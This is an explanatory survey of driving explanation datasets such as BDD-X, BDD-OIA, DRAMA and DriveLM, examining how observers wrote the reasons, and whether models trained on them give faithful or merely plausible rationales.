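# Human-annotated driving explanation datasets and what models trained on them learn

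## Whose reason does a driving explanation give?

A driving explanation dataset is a collection of road videos in which people have given reasons for what the car does, such as slowing down "because the light is red". Researchers use these datasets to train self-driving systems that produce a reason along with each maneuver, and then to grade those reasons. The people who supplied the reasons watched the videos but did not drive the car, and they could not see inside the software later trained on their explanations. A rationale is any sentence, label or answer that gives a reason for a driving action, and an observer rationale is one from somebody who watched but did not drive.

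*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, the oldest of the four main datasets. It covers 77 hours of dashcam video of human driving and gives a written description and reason for each of more than 26,000 actions. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, which replaces free text with a fixed menu of four actions and 21 reasons and covers 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets. For *DRAMA* (2022), Malla, Choi and colleagues collected 17,785 two-second scenes from Tokyo in which the driver braked, and asked annotators which object mattered and why it was a risk. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) links questions and answers about a traffic scene into a graph that runs from what is on the road, to what it may do next, to what the car should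 do. People wrote most of the answers for real street scenes, and hand-written rules generated the rest from a simulator.

### Driving models and the demand for reasons

A driving model is a learned system that turns camera images into steering, acceleration or a planned path. Engineers can build a self-driving car as a pipeline, in which one module detects cars and pedestrians and later modules use the detections to choose an action. An end-to-end model does the whole job in one network. Xu and colleagues argue for the single network on theoretical grounds, because every intermediate step in a pipeline can only lose visual information, while the network can use all of it. But after a crash, an engineer can inspect a pipeline module by module, whereas an end-to-end network has no separate modules to inspect. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) describe the usual remedy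 as repeatedly adding new data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

Many of these models learn by imitation. The training data are recordings of human driving, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to what the human did. The network that Kim and colleagues trained takes in the latest four video frames and the car's current motion, and puts out an acceleration and a change of course. The main part of its training loss is

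(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)²

summed over time, where a and c are the human driver's acceleration and change of course and â and ĉ are the network's. No reason appears anywhere in that sum. The part of a driving model that produces the action is the controller. If the model also produces rationales, they come from an explanation generator, which may share much of its machinery with the controller or very little.

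Kim and colleagues say that passengers will more readily accept a car that explains itself, better predict what it will do next, and be able to communicate with it. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) adds that explanations also serve developers who need to find faults, regulators who audit and certify, and whoever has to settle liability after an accident. These people do not all need the same thing. A nervous passenger may be content with an explanation that sounds sensible, but an accident investigator needs one that is true of this car on this occasion. The passenger needs that too, because an explanation that only sounds sensible can win trust that the car does not deserve.

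### A car brakes at a red light

In a hypothetical recording, a car approaches an intersection where the light is red and the car ahead has already stopped, and the driver brakes. Weeks later, an annotator watches the clip and types "because the light is red". A driving model trained on many such recordings then brakes at a similar intersection, and its explanation generator produces the same words.

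"Because" could now refer to the human driver's actual reason, the reason the annotator inferred from the video, or the features of the scene that would have changed the trained controller's output had they been different. All three can differ in this one scene. Perhaps the driver meant to let a passenger out at the corner and would have braked on green too. The annotator, who can't know this, names the light, as almost anyone would. The controller responded only to the car ahead.

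In ordinary traffic, the annotator's explanation is probably close to the driver's actual reason. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can know what the driver was thinking, but argue that the visible evidence is usually enough, as when a right-turn sign explains a right turn. Most people who brake at a red light do brake because of the light. This argument relies on the annotator and driver both being people who know the rules of the road, so it does not apply to a network trained to match accelerations.

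The braking alone is also not enough to tell what the controller responded to. The following example compares what three simple controllers do when one element of the scene changes.

| Controller responds to | Red light, car ahead stopped | Red light, nobody ahead | Green light, car ahead stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| the light only | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| the car ahead only | brakes | drives on | brakes |
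| either one | brakes | brakes | brakes |

The three controllers behave identically in the recorded scene, and "because the light is red" sounds right for each. But with no car ahead, the controller that responds only to cars runs the red light. A passenger who had heard the same explanation at every intersection that week would have expected it to stop. The controller in the bottom row brakes for either a red light or a car ahead, so removing only one of them changes nothing, and a full explanation has to name both. Xu and colleagues allow for such cases in BDD-OIA, which accepts several reasons for one action. In *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion*, Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020) conclude that a generator with access only to the final action cannot recover the cause, since a red light, a pedestrian and a stop sign all lead to the same braking.

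### Do real controllers respond to the wrong thing?

A model that imitates human drivers can respond to the wrong cues, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the lamp is on, but then fail on the road, where the lamp stays off until the network itself brakes. The paper also cites measurements from an earlier experiment in a near-photorealistic video game. A model with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than a model without it, yet collided about twice as often when it drove (6.49 against 3.38, with wide error margins on both). Predicting human actions well therefore did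 not show that the model had learned the human's reasons.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Among the best-known examples, it lists a driving policy that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also includes cases from robot manipulation.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a case very close to the red-light scene in GTRS, a model that rates many candidate paths, with a separate output for each criterion, including compliance with traffic lights. They broke the network's internal activity down into features and identified those that respond to a vehicle directly ahead. They then reset these features to their average values, one at a time, and measured how much each rating changed. Resetting "car ahead" features changed the traffic-light rating. Motzkus and Bernhard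 attribute this to co-occurrence in the data, where a close lead vehicle often indicates an intersection. They show that a lead car influences the rating, but not that GTRS ignores the light, as the controller in the table's middle row does. GTRS's measured compliance with traffic lights was nearly perfect.

Ben-Younes and colleagues state an assumption that usually goes unstated. They wanted to train an explanation generator on the reasons behind their own network's decisions but had no such data, so they assumed that a system trained to mimic a human driver has the same reasons as the human. If the recordings include plenty of red lights with an empty road ahead, a controller that responds only to cars will make errors there, and training will push it to respond to the light. The assumption is therefore safest for causes that often occur alone and weakest for causes that nearly always occur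 together, where the recordings also cannot reveal that a controller relies on the wrong cause.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. For a controller that responds only to the car ahead, "because the light is red" is plausible but unfaithful, while "because the car ahead has stopped" is both plausible and faithful. For de Haan and colleagues' confused network, "because the brake lamp on the dashboard is on" would be faithful but implausible, since any passenger would take it for a malfunction.

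Jacovi and Goldberg give an example that closely fits the driving datasets, in which a separate component is trained on explanations that people wrote and generates text about a model's decision. They argue that plausibility then dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They also warn against asking people to judge faithfulness at all. Anyone who needs the explanation does not know how the model reached its output, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. The same objection applies to human-written answer keys, which record what a model should have responded to.

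An explanation simplifies, so some mismatch with the underlying process is unavoidable. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather measure degrees of faithfulness than require perfect faithfulness. The degree may vary between tasks and between kinds of input. A driving model's rationales could be reliable on an open highway and misleading in a queue at a junction.

It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is because the true reasons behind a prediction are usually unknown, as Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. To create a known reason, they took language models trained on human-written explanations and inserted words into the input until the prediction changed. They then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. On a dataset of common-sense questions, the test found unfaithful explanations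 in up to 44 percent of cases. The test covers only one kind of failure, so this figure does not estimate overall unfaithfulness, but it shows that models trained on human explanations can still often give unfaithful ones.

### Introspective explanations and rationalizations

Kim and colleagues made a related distinction for driving two years before Jacovi and Goldberg's paper. In their usage, an introspective explanation draws on the controller's internal state, while a rationalization justifies the action after the fact without drawing on that state. They hold that rationalizations can help passengers accept the car but do much less for anyone who wants to understand or predict it. In one of their test clips, the controller's output depended on the vehicle in front. Explanation generators that used image regions aligned with the controller's produced sentences such as "because the car in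 front is moving slowly", while the generator without this alignment produced "because it's turning to the right".

Whether an explanation is a rationalization or introspective depends on where it comes from, which does not settle whether it is faithful, that is, true. A rationalization can be right by luck, as when it cites a traffic light that really did matter. An introspective explanation can be wrong, because a generator with access to the controller's state may still learn to produce whatever an annotator would have written. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the problem comes from the annotations. The human sentences in BDD-X are themselves observers' rationalizations of what a driver did, and people cannot supply the controller's actual reasons.

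In newer systems, the explanation and the driving may be less closely tied than they look. Vision-language-action models write a rationale, then plan a path with that text as part of the input. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing the rationale and measuring how far the path moved. They subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared the remainder with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The change in meaning with the largest effect, a rewritten decision given to Alpamayo-1.5, moved the path only 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Another model, AutoVLA, planned a path to the side its rationale named in 187 of 202 scenes, yet deleting the rationale moved its path more than changing the meaning did. Text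 and path can agree without either depending on the other, because both derive from the same images. They can also diverge, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work in which slight changes to the camera image altered the actions of Alpamayo-R1, a predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5, enough to cause collisions, while its rationales stayed the same.

The driving explanation datasets therefore raise two questions. The first is whether models trained on observer rationales learn to produce the sentence an onlooker would write or one that is true of their own controller. The second is whether the usual scores can show which of these a model has learned. Most of those scores rate how closely a generated sentence matches a human-written reference text. In the red-light scene, the reference text is "because the light is red". A generator attached to the car-only controller gets full marks for repeating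 that text and loses marks for giving the true reason.

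## How the annotators wrote their reasons

Reference texts such as "because the light is red" come from people who watched driving video and answered a question about it. The four main datasets differ in who the annotators were, what video they watched and, most of all, what they were asked. BDD-X workers explained what a driver had done, while BDD-OIA workers marked the actions a driver could take. DRAMA's annotators picked out a hazard and explained its behavior, and DriveLM's annotators filled in a long questionnaire about objects, forecasts and sensible maneuvers.

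### The people and their role

Kim and colleagues recruited the BDD-X annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and selected workers who knew US driving rules. They asked each worker to imagine being a driving instructor and report what the driver was doing and why. The role matters because an instructor judges driving against the rules of the road. If a learner brakes at a red light only because the car behind makes him nervous, the instructor will probably still attribute the braking to the light. Workers who take the role seriously will tend to give the reason that would justify the action, and Kim and colleagues call this part of the annotation the "action justification".

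Xu and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk for BDD-OIA, but they do not say how they chose the workers or whether they gave them a role. Malla and colleagues do not describe DRAMA's annotators either, though they warn that errors of interpretation may bias human labels.

For DriveLM, Sima and colleagues employed annotators with driving experience, who worked in Chinese. The team translated the annotators' answers with a list of matching phrases, used the language model GPT-3.5 for whatever the list did not cover, and corrected its output by hand. They also provide a second version in which GPT-3.5, told to keep the meaning, rewrote the questions and answers in smoother English. Some of the wording that a model learns from this version therefore comes from GPT-3.5 rather than the annotators.

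For the smaller *Rank2Tell* project, Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues asked annotators to imagine themselves as the driver. The researchers gave each of 116 intersection clips to five people of different ages and driving experience because they expected people to disagree about which road users matter.

### What the annotators could see

The BDD-X videos last about 40 seconds and come from a dashboard camera mounted behind the front mirror. Workers could pause and skip forward or back as they looked for activities that were "interesting and justifiable", and they marked when each one started and ended. A typical video had three or four, so each reason covers roughly ten seconds of driving.

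Kim and colleagues trained their controller on a much poorer version of these recordings, reduced to ten frames a second and 90 by 160 pixels. The controller takes in four frames at a time, spanning less than half a second, though its memory retains some information from earlier frames. A worker could read a distant street sign that may be illegible at the lower resolution. However, the controller also receives the car's measured speed and course, which the worker had to judge by eye.

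The gap between what the annotator saw and what the model sees is wider in BDD-OIA. Workers annotated five-second clips, but Xu and colleagues used only the final frame of each clip in their experiments. If a cyclist has been drifting toward the car's lane for three seconds, the last frame shows only a cyclist near the lane. If the worker gave the cyclist as the reason to slow down, the network has to produce the same reason without seeing the motion that prompted it. It can do that only by learning what kind of still image tends to go with that label.

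DriveLM's annotators had the widest view, with all six of the car's cameras stitched together. The drives came from nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings. According to the appendix by Sima and colleagues, the annotators first reviewed the entire clip and picked out key frames that were rich in information and might precede a change. They then marked the objects in those frames that were relevant to the car's driving, with boxes from the original nuScenes labels to help them, before answering questions. The appendix does not mention hiding the later part of the clip from them at any point.

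### Clips chosen because the driver braked

For annotation, Xu and colleagues wanted scenes that call for a decision, so they chose clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Their project page gives a looser rule, more than five of either. The resulting images average 8.0 pedestrians, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K, the larger collection the clips come from. They selected clips by what was in the street, not by how the driver reacted to it.

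Malla and colleagues selected scenes by the driver's reaction. They recorded 91 hours of driving in Tokyo, along with signals from the car's internal data network, which register braking. They kept moments when the driver braked in response to something outside the car and cut them into two-second scenes, just under ten hours in total. Annotators first judged whether each scene contained any risk, and they answered yes for 17,066 scenes, or 95.95 percent.

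That percentage is weak evidence that the annotators can recognize risk, because DRAMA's clips were selected for braking and drivers usually brake for something. It also doesn't measure how often risky moments occur in Tokyo traffic. Careful annotators would report a risk in most of these clips, but so would annotators who saw the car slow down and looked for a hazard to explain it. Distinguishing between the two would require a comparison set of clips without braking, which DRAMA lacks. The annotators did not say yes automatically, since in the other 719 scenes the driver braked and the annotator saw no risk.

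The filter also removes the evidence that would show whether an object matters. Suppose a parked van appears in 500 scenes where the driver braked and in 20,000 where the driver passed it at a steady speed. In the full recordings, a parked van is a poor predictor of braking. In the filtered set, the driver brakes in every scene with a parked van, and an annotator who has to name the risk will often name the van. A model trained on these captions can learn what people name once a car has braked, but it gets no examples of drivers passing the same object without reacting.

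Sachdeva and colleagues criticize DRAMA's filter, which relies on the brake signal. They chose their own clips by hand, which they consider more accurate. Their selection is also restricted, since all the clips show intersections. But it includes clips whether or not the driver braked, so annotators can also see road users the driver did not respond to.

### The question behind each "because"

The red-light scene from the previous section, with a car already stopped ahead, shows how far the four questions differ.

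BDD-X workers describe what the car is doing in one box and explain why in another. Kim and colleagues separated the boxes after preliminary studies in which this helped workers understand the task. Their illustration of the interface uses a dummy entry in which the car is stopping because the light is red. BDD-X is the only one of the four datasets in which workers give the reason for an action the driver actually performed.

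The explanations come from workers rather than from the drivers. Kim and colleagues considered having drivers report their own reasons, but thought this would be hard, if not impossible, to arrange for every action. They acknowledge that the workers' sentences are rationalizations, but call them "ground truth" when they score their models.

BDD-OIA workers tick reasons rather than write them. In the red-light scene, a worker would tick "stop/slow down" with "traffic light" as the reason, and could add "obstacle: car". The worker could also tick "turn right" if the car is in a turning lane and the turn is allowed, even though the driver did not turn right and may never have thought of it. Xu and colleagues wanted labels for all possible actions because, they argue, a driver's choice mostly reflects where the driver wants to go and does not show that other actions were impossible. The driver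 turned or changed lanes in only 205 of the 11,236 training images with labels taken from the car's motion sensors, so a network trained on those choices gets very few examples of turns. Labeling possible actions solves that problem, but it means that many of the reasons in BDD-OIA belong to actions that nobody took, and these cannot explain the driver's behavior, let alone a controller's.

The turn labels need a further qualification. In the caption of their table of categories, Xu and colleagues state that the reasons for turns and lane changes explain why the action is not possible. That fits "no lane", "obstacles" and "solid line", but not "on the turn lane", "traffic light allows" or "front car turning", which speak in favor of turning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) makes the division explicit in a logical rule:

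can turn AND NOT cannot turn → turn left

Here "can turn" is true if at least one of the three favorable reasons is true, and "cannot turn" is true if at least one of the three unfavorable reasons is true. A worker can therefore tick reasons for a turn, reasons against it, or both.

Workers seem to have read "possible" more strictly for driving on and stopping. The dataset has 12,491 labels for moving forward and 10,432 for stopping or slowing, which total 22,923, one fewer than the number of clips. Workers evidently treated the two as alternatives and marked what the situation called for. If they had taken "possible" literally, they would have ticked "stop" for almost every clip, because a car can nearly always stop.

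The counts for individual reasons are less trustworthy. Xu and colleagues list 5,255 cases in which a cyclist or other rider was the obstacle that made the car stop, but only 233 for cars and 163 for pedestrians. These counts are hard to believe because the street images show almost twelve vehicles each. They also list 3,660 solid lines on the right and 316 on the left, although in the United States a solid line on the driver's left often separates oncoming traffic. Swapped rows would explain these counts, but the paper's running text repeats some of the same values without comment. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) prints identical counts, but they are probably not independent, since *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* credits its table of the counts to Xu and colleagues.

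Even if the obstacle rows are swapped, the largest obstacle count for stopping is 5,255, less than a quarter of the clips, although the clips are full of people and vehicles. So the workers ticked an object only when they judged that it affected the action. This matches Xu and colleagues' focus on "action-inducing" objects, which excludes parked cars and people on the sidewalk.

Some later research treats the ticks more like a list of what is in the scene. In neuro-symbolic systems, a network recognizes concepts and fixed logical rules derive the action from them. Researchers test these systems for reasoning shortcuts, in which the network reaches the right action through the wrong concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses BDD-OIA as its real-world test, with the workers' reasons as the concepts. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic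 Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) cuts the list to six concepts and the actions to stopping or going forward. It adds traffic rules written by experts, but only as soft preferences, so that a faulty rule cannot exclude the correct answer. The concern about shortcuts is close to the question of faithfulness, but the concept labels are workers' judgments about what mattered, so a network that correctly detects a pedestrian the worker thought irrelevant can be scored as wrong.

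The reasons in DRAMA usually explain another road user's behavior, not the driver's. Once annotators had found a risk, they marked one important object and described what it was, its features and motion, and where it was. The last question listed in Malla and colleagues' supplement is "'Why' is the object behaving the way it is?" Elsewhere they describe the "why" answers as reasoning about risk, but their published examples fit the narrower question about the object's behavior. In one, a vehicle stands still "because it is being unloaded", and in another, a pedestrian walks in the road because there is no sidewalk.

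In the red-light scene, a DRAMA annotator has to choose between the car ahead and the light. An annotator who picks the car can write that it has stopped because of the red light. That explains the other car's behavior but leaves the reader to infer why the recording car braked. An annotator who picks the light records its color and position but no "why", because Malla and colleagues hold that traffic lights, signs and cones neither move nor respond to outside factors. Since annotators can pick only one object per scene, they also cannot record that either the light or the car would have been enough reason to brake. In answer to a separate question, they give advice on what the driver should do to avoid the risk, such as "stop" or "slow down".

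HAD, an earlier collection of 5,744 clips, also contains advice, in which people tell the vehicle what to do or attend to. Malla and colleagues list HAD as having no "why" answers.

DriveLM has far more questions than the other datasets. Five specialists wrote question templates based on how people make driving decisions, and Sima and colleagues showed annotators all of them for every key frame. Most questions had answer options and a blank for other answers, and annotators could skip any that did not suit the scene. The 4,871 frames have an average of 91.4 question-answer pairs each. Software used existing nuScenes labels to answer some of the questions about what is on the road, but people answered the roughly 300,000 questions about what may happen next and what the car should do, or about 61 per frame.

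For the red-light scene, an annotator using one template would state what the car could do given the vehicle ahead, why it would do that, and how probable the action is. One published answer to this template is that the car could decelerate gradually without braking to keep a safe distance, with high probability. Here the annotator gives a purpose as the reason for an action they consider suitable.

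Sima and colleagues instead compute the driving decision in the DriveLM graph from the path the car went on to take, which they sort into five classes of speed and five of steering. The graph therefore combines the annotators' view of what the car could do with a measurement of what the human driver did next. If an annotator recommends slowing for a pedestrian at the curb and the driver keeps going, the graph contains a reason for slowing down and a decision to continue. The paper describes no check for such conflicts.

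### What quality checks can catch

Kim and colleagues required BDD-X workers to pass a qualification test and checked some of the annotations by hand. They also had two workers annotate some of the videos independently to measure agreement. Sima and colleagues describe the most thorough procedure. They grouped the annotations into batches of eight clips, inspected ten percent of the data in each batch, and had the annotators redo the whole batch if too much of the sample fell short. They do not state the threshold. Xu and colleagues describe no quality check for BDD-OIA. Malla and colleagues refer readers to their supplement for DRAMA's procedure, but the supplement covers only the blurring of faces and license plates.

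Such checks can remove careless work, like a reason that mentions a truck where there is none, but they can't establish that a reason was the driver's. The inspector sees the same recording as the annotator and can't ask the driver either, so he can only judge whether the reason fits the scene. If a BDD-X worker correctly guessed that the driver had braked to let a passenger out, an inspector who saw a red light would probably reject that answer and accept the red light as the reason, even though it was false. When annotators must redo a batch until inspectors accept it, their reasons move toward what the inspectors find plausible.

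The table sets the four procedures side by side.

| | BDD-X | BDD-OIA | DRAMA | DriveLM-nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Mechanical Turk workers who know US driving rules | Mechanical Turk workers | not described | people with driving experience |
| Material | 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds | 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets | 17,785 two-second scenes with braking | 4,871 key frames from longer clips |
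| Question behind the reason | Why did the driver do this? | Which actions are possible, and what speaks for or against them? | Why is this object behaving as it is? | What could the car do, and why? |
| Form of the reason | free text in its own box | ticks on a list of 21 | free text, combined with other answers into a caption | mostly answer options, some free text |
| View of later events | whole video, with rewind | nothing after the clip's last frame | whole scene | whole clip reviewed first |
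| Quality checks described | qualification test, selective inspection | none | none | ten percent of each batch, with rework |

### Hindsight

Most of these annotators knew what happened after the action they were explaining. Suppose a car begins to slow, and two seconds later a pedestrian steps off the curb in front of it. A BDD-X worker who has watched the whole video marks the slowing and writes "because a pedestrian is crossing". The driver may have noticed that the pedestrian intended to cross, or may have slowed for a pothole, which gave the pedestrian a chance to cross. But the explanation is false of a controller that slows at the same moment, because the controller has received only the frames up to that point, and none of them shows a pedestrian crossing. At best it responded to someone standing at the curb. Any rationale that cites a later event is false of a controller for the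 same reason, though other observer rationales may be true of it.

Workers may have based some explanations on what they saw later in the video. In one of the examples with which Kim and colleagues introduce BDD-X, the car slows down "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The worker could have foreseen the merge from the ramp, but could also have watched it happen and then gone back to explain the slowing. In another example, a car slows to a stop beside a row of parked cars, and the worker explains that there was nowhere to park. This assumes that the driver wanted to park, which the worker may well have inferred from what the car did afterward.

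Hindsight can also help annotators identify the driver's reason. For example, a driver may slow for an upcoming right turn, but an annotator who sees only the slowing might attribute it to a nearby cyclist. An annotator who watches the rest of the video sees the turn and can give the right reason. However, that rationale fits a controller without route information less well, because such a controller cannot slow in anticipation of the turn.

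Sachdeva and colleagues gave annotators the driver's intended direction without showing them what happened next. They object that DRAMA's annotators had to watch the entire clip to label where the car was heading, whereas a real driver cannot see the future. Their own annotators saw only the four seconds of video before the frame in question. An arrow on the image showed whether the car would turn left, turn right or go straight at the intersection, and a number showed its speed. The arrow comes from the later part of the recording, but it gave annotators only information the driver presumably already had.

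The other datasets differ in how much hindsight they allow. DRAMA's annotators had at most two seconds of it. BDD-OIA's may have had almost none, because they saw nothing after the clip's last frame, which is the frame the models use. This assumes that their labels refer to the end of the clip, which Xu and colleagues imply by their choice of frame but do not state. DriveLM's annotators reviewed the full clip before answering any questions. Knowing the outcome makes their answers to forecasting questions, such as what a nearby vehicle will do next, more accurate. It is a problem when the same annotator explains what the car should do, because no driver or controller could have known the outcome at that frame.

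No one knows how often hindsight changed the annotators' reasons. To test this directly, researchers could ask two groups of annotators to explain the same actions, showing one group the full video and the other a video that ends when the action begins, and then compare their reasons. None of the four teams reports such a comparison.

### A reason for every action

The procedures also make it hard to record an action without a reason. In BDD-X, workers justify every action they describe, but they choose which actions to describe, and the instructions steer them toward justifiable ones. If a driver drifts within the lane or taps the brake for no visible cause, the worker is likely to leave the action out or give it a reason that fits the scene. As a result, the driving described in BDD-X looks more reasonable than the driving in the recordings.

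Xu and colleagues deliberately cover only actions caused by other objects, leaving out those that don't depend on other objects, such as slowing down on an empty desert freeway to save energy. They argue that actions caused by other objects have few possible causes, so a short list of reasons is enough, and that rare cases can be added later. This argument is fair for visible causes, but the list has no entry for a driver who is lost, tired or looking for an address. A worker who suspects one of these can only tick a different reason or leave the reasons blank.

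DRAMA and DriveLM gave annotators somewhat more room to leave questions unanswered. DRAMA annotators who saw no risk could say so and skip the questions about objects. Malla and colleagues also show a pedestrian scene in which the risk came from what they call internal stimuli and the "why" was left empty. Sima and colleagues let DriveLM annotators skip questions in case a template did not suit the scene, but encouraged them to answer everything. Neither paper describes an answer for annotators who see the car slow down but cannot tell why.

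Requiring a reason has its clearest effect when nothing is happening. People don't normally explain why a car continues along a street, but workers had to fill in a reason on the BDD-X form, so they wrote ones such as "because the street is clear". BDD-OIA includes "road is clear" in its list of reasons. In one of DriveLM's published answers, another car keeps its speed because "there is no safety issue".

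Such a reason is usually true of a human driver, if uninformative, since most people would have slowed down for an obstacle, but it may be false of a controller. The controller of Kim and colleagues receives the car's current speed, and a network with that input can learn to keep going mainly because it is already moving, much like the policy in the previous section that learned that a stopped car stays stopped. The faithful reason would then be "because the car was already moving", which a driving instructor has no cause to write and which is not among BDD-OIA's 21 reasons.

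## What the written reasons contain

Phrases like "because the street is clear" are common in BDD-X. In Kim and colleagues' published word counts for its reasons, "clear" occurs 3,660 times, more often than "stop" or "lane". The most common words are "traffic" (7,486), "light" (6,116) and "red" (3,979), while "pedestrian" occurs only 649 times. The counts combine all forms of a word and leave out function words such as "the". We can't tell from them how many reasons cite a signal, because "traffic" can refer to a traffic light or a line of cars.

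### A small vocabulary

Kim and colleagues found 1,668 different words in the training set's reasons and 906 in its action descriptions, and concluded that the reasons are more diverse. Part of the difference arises because the reasons are longer, and longer texts nearly always contain more different words. Malla and colleagues found that a BDD-X reason averages 8.9 words and the whole entry 13.9, which leaves five for the action.

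Some reasons are far more specific than the common words suggest. In one, a car stops behind a truck to wait for an oncoming car to pass, and in another, a car pulls over to the left to avoid a large pothole. These examples are probably not typical, because Kim and colleagues picked them to show complex reasoning and attention to detail.

DRAMA's captions use 992 different words and total 306,708 words. These counts must cover the whole captions, including what the object looks like and where it is, although Malla and colleagues describe them as the vocabulary of the reasoning. The total matches the number of captions (17,066) times their average length (17.97 words). Of the 992 words, 112 make up 86.7 percent of the total, so an average caption of 18 words contains only two or three of the other 880.

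That percentage may make the reasons look more uniform than they are. The 112 words are those that appear in captions for all three kinds of object (vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists, and infrastructure), and they include articles, prepositions, colors and "because". Any large set of English captions would share many of them. A larger vocabulary also doesn't always mean more varied reasons. Captions about pedestrians and cyclists use more different words than captions about vehicles, 608 against 533, although they contain only about a third as much text. Much of this variety probably comes from words for clothing, since annotators described people by their shirts and pants.

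Vocabulary also depends on how researchers assemble the sentences. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes a London dataset with 491 driving sequences and a vocabulary of 34 words. Its sentences are uniform because the researchers built them from labels.

### How far two workers agree

Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 BDD-X training videos. The workers agreed only loosely on what needed explaining. In 72 percent of the videos, their action counts differed by less than three, but a typical video has only three or four actions. Kim and colleagues also compared timing by dividing the time that both workers marked by the time that at least one of them marked. The average was 0.63. If one worker marked seconds 10 to 20 and the other marked seconds 12 to 22, the result would be 0.67.

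They compared the wording using CIDEr, a score that is higher when texts share word sequences, especially distinctive ones, and that can go well above 100. They compared texts only where the timing overlap was above 0.5, so the scores leave out actions that only one of the workers explained.

| Texts compared | CIDEr, actions | CIDEr, reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers, same part of the video | 142.60 | 97.49 |
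| Random pairs | 39.40 | 28.39 |
| Two workers who described the action in identical words | – | 200.72 |
| A reason from a different video with the same action description | – | 136.72 |

Two workers' reasons for the same part of a video score 3.4 times as high as randomly paired reasons. Descriptions of actions score higher, but so do random pairs of them, and the ratio is similar at 3.6. The study therefore gives little evidence that people agree less about why a car did something than about what it did.

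This agreement can show that the workers saw the same scene and know the same conventions, but like the quality checks, it cannot show that they named the driver's actual reason.

Some models' reasons match the workers' reasons more closely than the workers' reasons match each other. *RAG-Driver* (2024) lists CIDEr scores between 102.6 and 109.1 for the reasons of three recent models, compared with 97.49 for two people. The comparison is rough because the models wrote about different videos and the papers may not use the same variant of CIDEr. The models may score higher because training on thousands of reasons lets them settle on the most common phrasing, while each worker picks their own words.

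### Guessing the reason from the action

In 165 cases, both workers wrote the same action description, usually a common one like "the car slows down", and their reasons scored 200.72 against each other. As a baseline, Kim and colleagues used a reason from a different video with the same action description, which scored 136.72, about 68 percent as high. Much of what workers write to explain why a car slows down would evidently also fit many other videos of cars slowing down.

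The remaining 64 points reflect agreement about the clip. If both workers saw a pedestrian step into the road, both are likely to mention it, while a reason written for another video would mention one only by chance.

The 68 percent is a ratio of scores, not the share of reasons that can be guessed. A borrowed reason can be wrong and still earn points for shared words, for example if it mentions a green light instead of a red one. The 165 cases are also only about 4 percent of the actions expected in 998 videos, and they are unlikely to be typical. Workers who use a standard sentence for the action may well do the same for the reason, which would explain why borrowed reasons score higher here (136.72) than two workers' reasons for the same clip do overall (97.49).

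BDD-OIA's list of reasons allows a cruder estimate. By Xu and colleagues' count, workers ticked "move forward" 12,491 times and "traffic light is green" 7,805 times. Someone who always gave "traffic light is green" as the reason for moving forward would match one of the workers' ticks in about 62 percent of cases without looking at the images.

The action can also be guessed from the reason. Zhang, Kollaa and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Situational Reasoning for Traffic Understanding*, turned the sentence pairs of BDD-X into a multiple-choice test without video. The test-taker is given a reason and picks which of four actions goes with it. The researchers found the range of actions "relatively limited", sorted the actions into seven classes, such as stopping, merging and turning, and drew the wrong answers from these classes. They also removed repeated pairs and refined the 255 test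 questions by hand. A language model got 30.9 percent right before training on such questions, not much better than the 25 percent expected from chance, and 89.4 percent after training on 14,039 of them. A majority vote of three people got 95 percent.

The action is probably easier to guess from the reason than the reason from the action, since drivers nearly always stop at a red light but also stop for many other reasons. A matching action and reason are therefore weak evidence that the annotator looked closely at the scene.

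Stock reasons may come partly from asking onlookers instead of drivers. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on drivers' explanations of their own actions. A reason borrowed from another event with the same action scored barely higher than a random one (0.012 against 0.010 on BLEU-4, another score for shared wording). The two results are hard to compare directly because the tests used different scores and people probably vary their wording more when they speak than when they type.

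Researchers can also favor stock reasons on purpose. In the DAAD-X dataset, annotators watch driving videos and pick reasons from fixed lists. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) says that because explanations are subjective, the DAAD-X team "initially selected the most obvious ones".

### Sorting the reasons by situation

*X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed linguistic analysis of BDD-X, covering 16,392 explanations. It joins each action and its reason into one text, averaging 13.8 words, and examines the situation each text describes, its vocabulary and its grammar.

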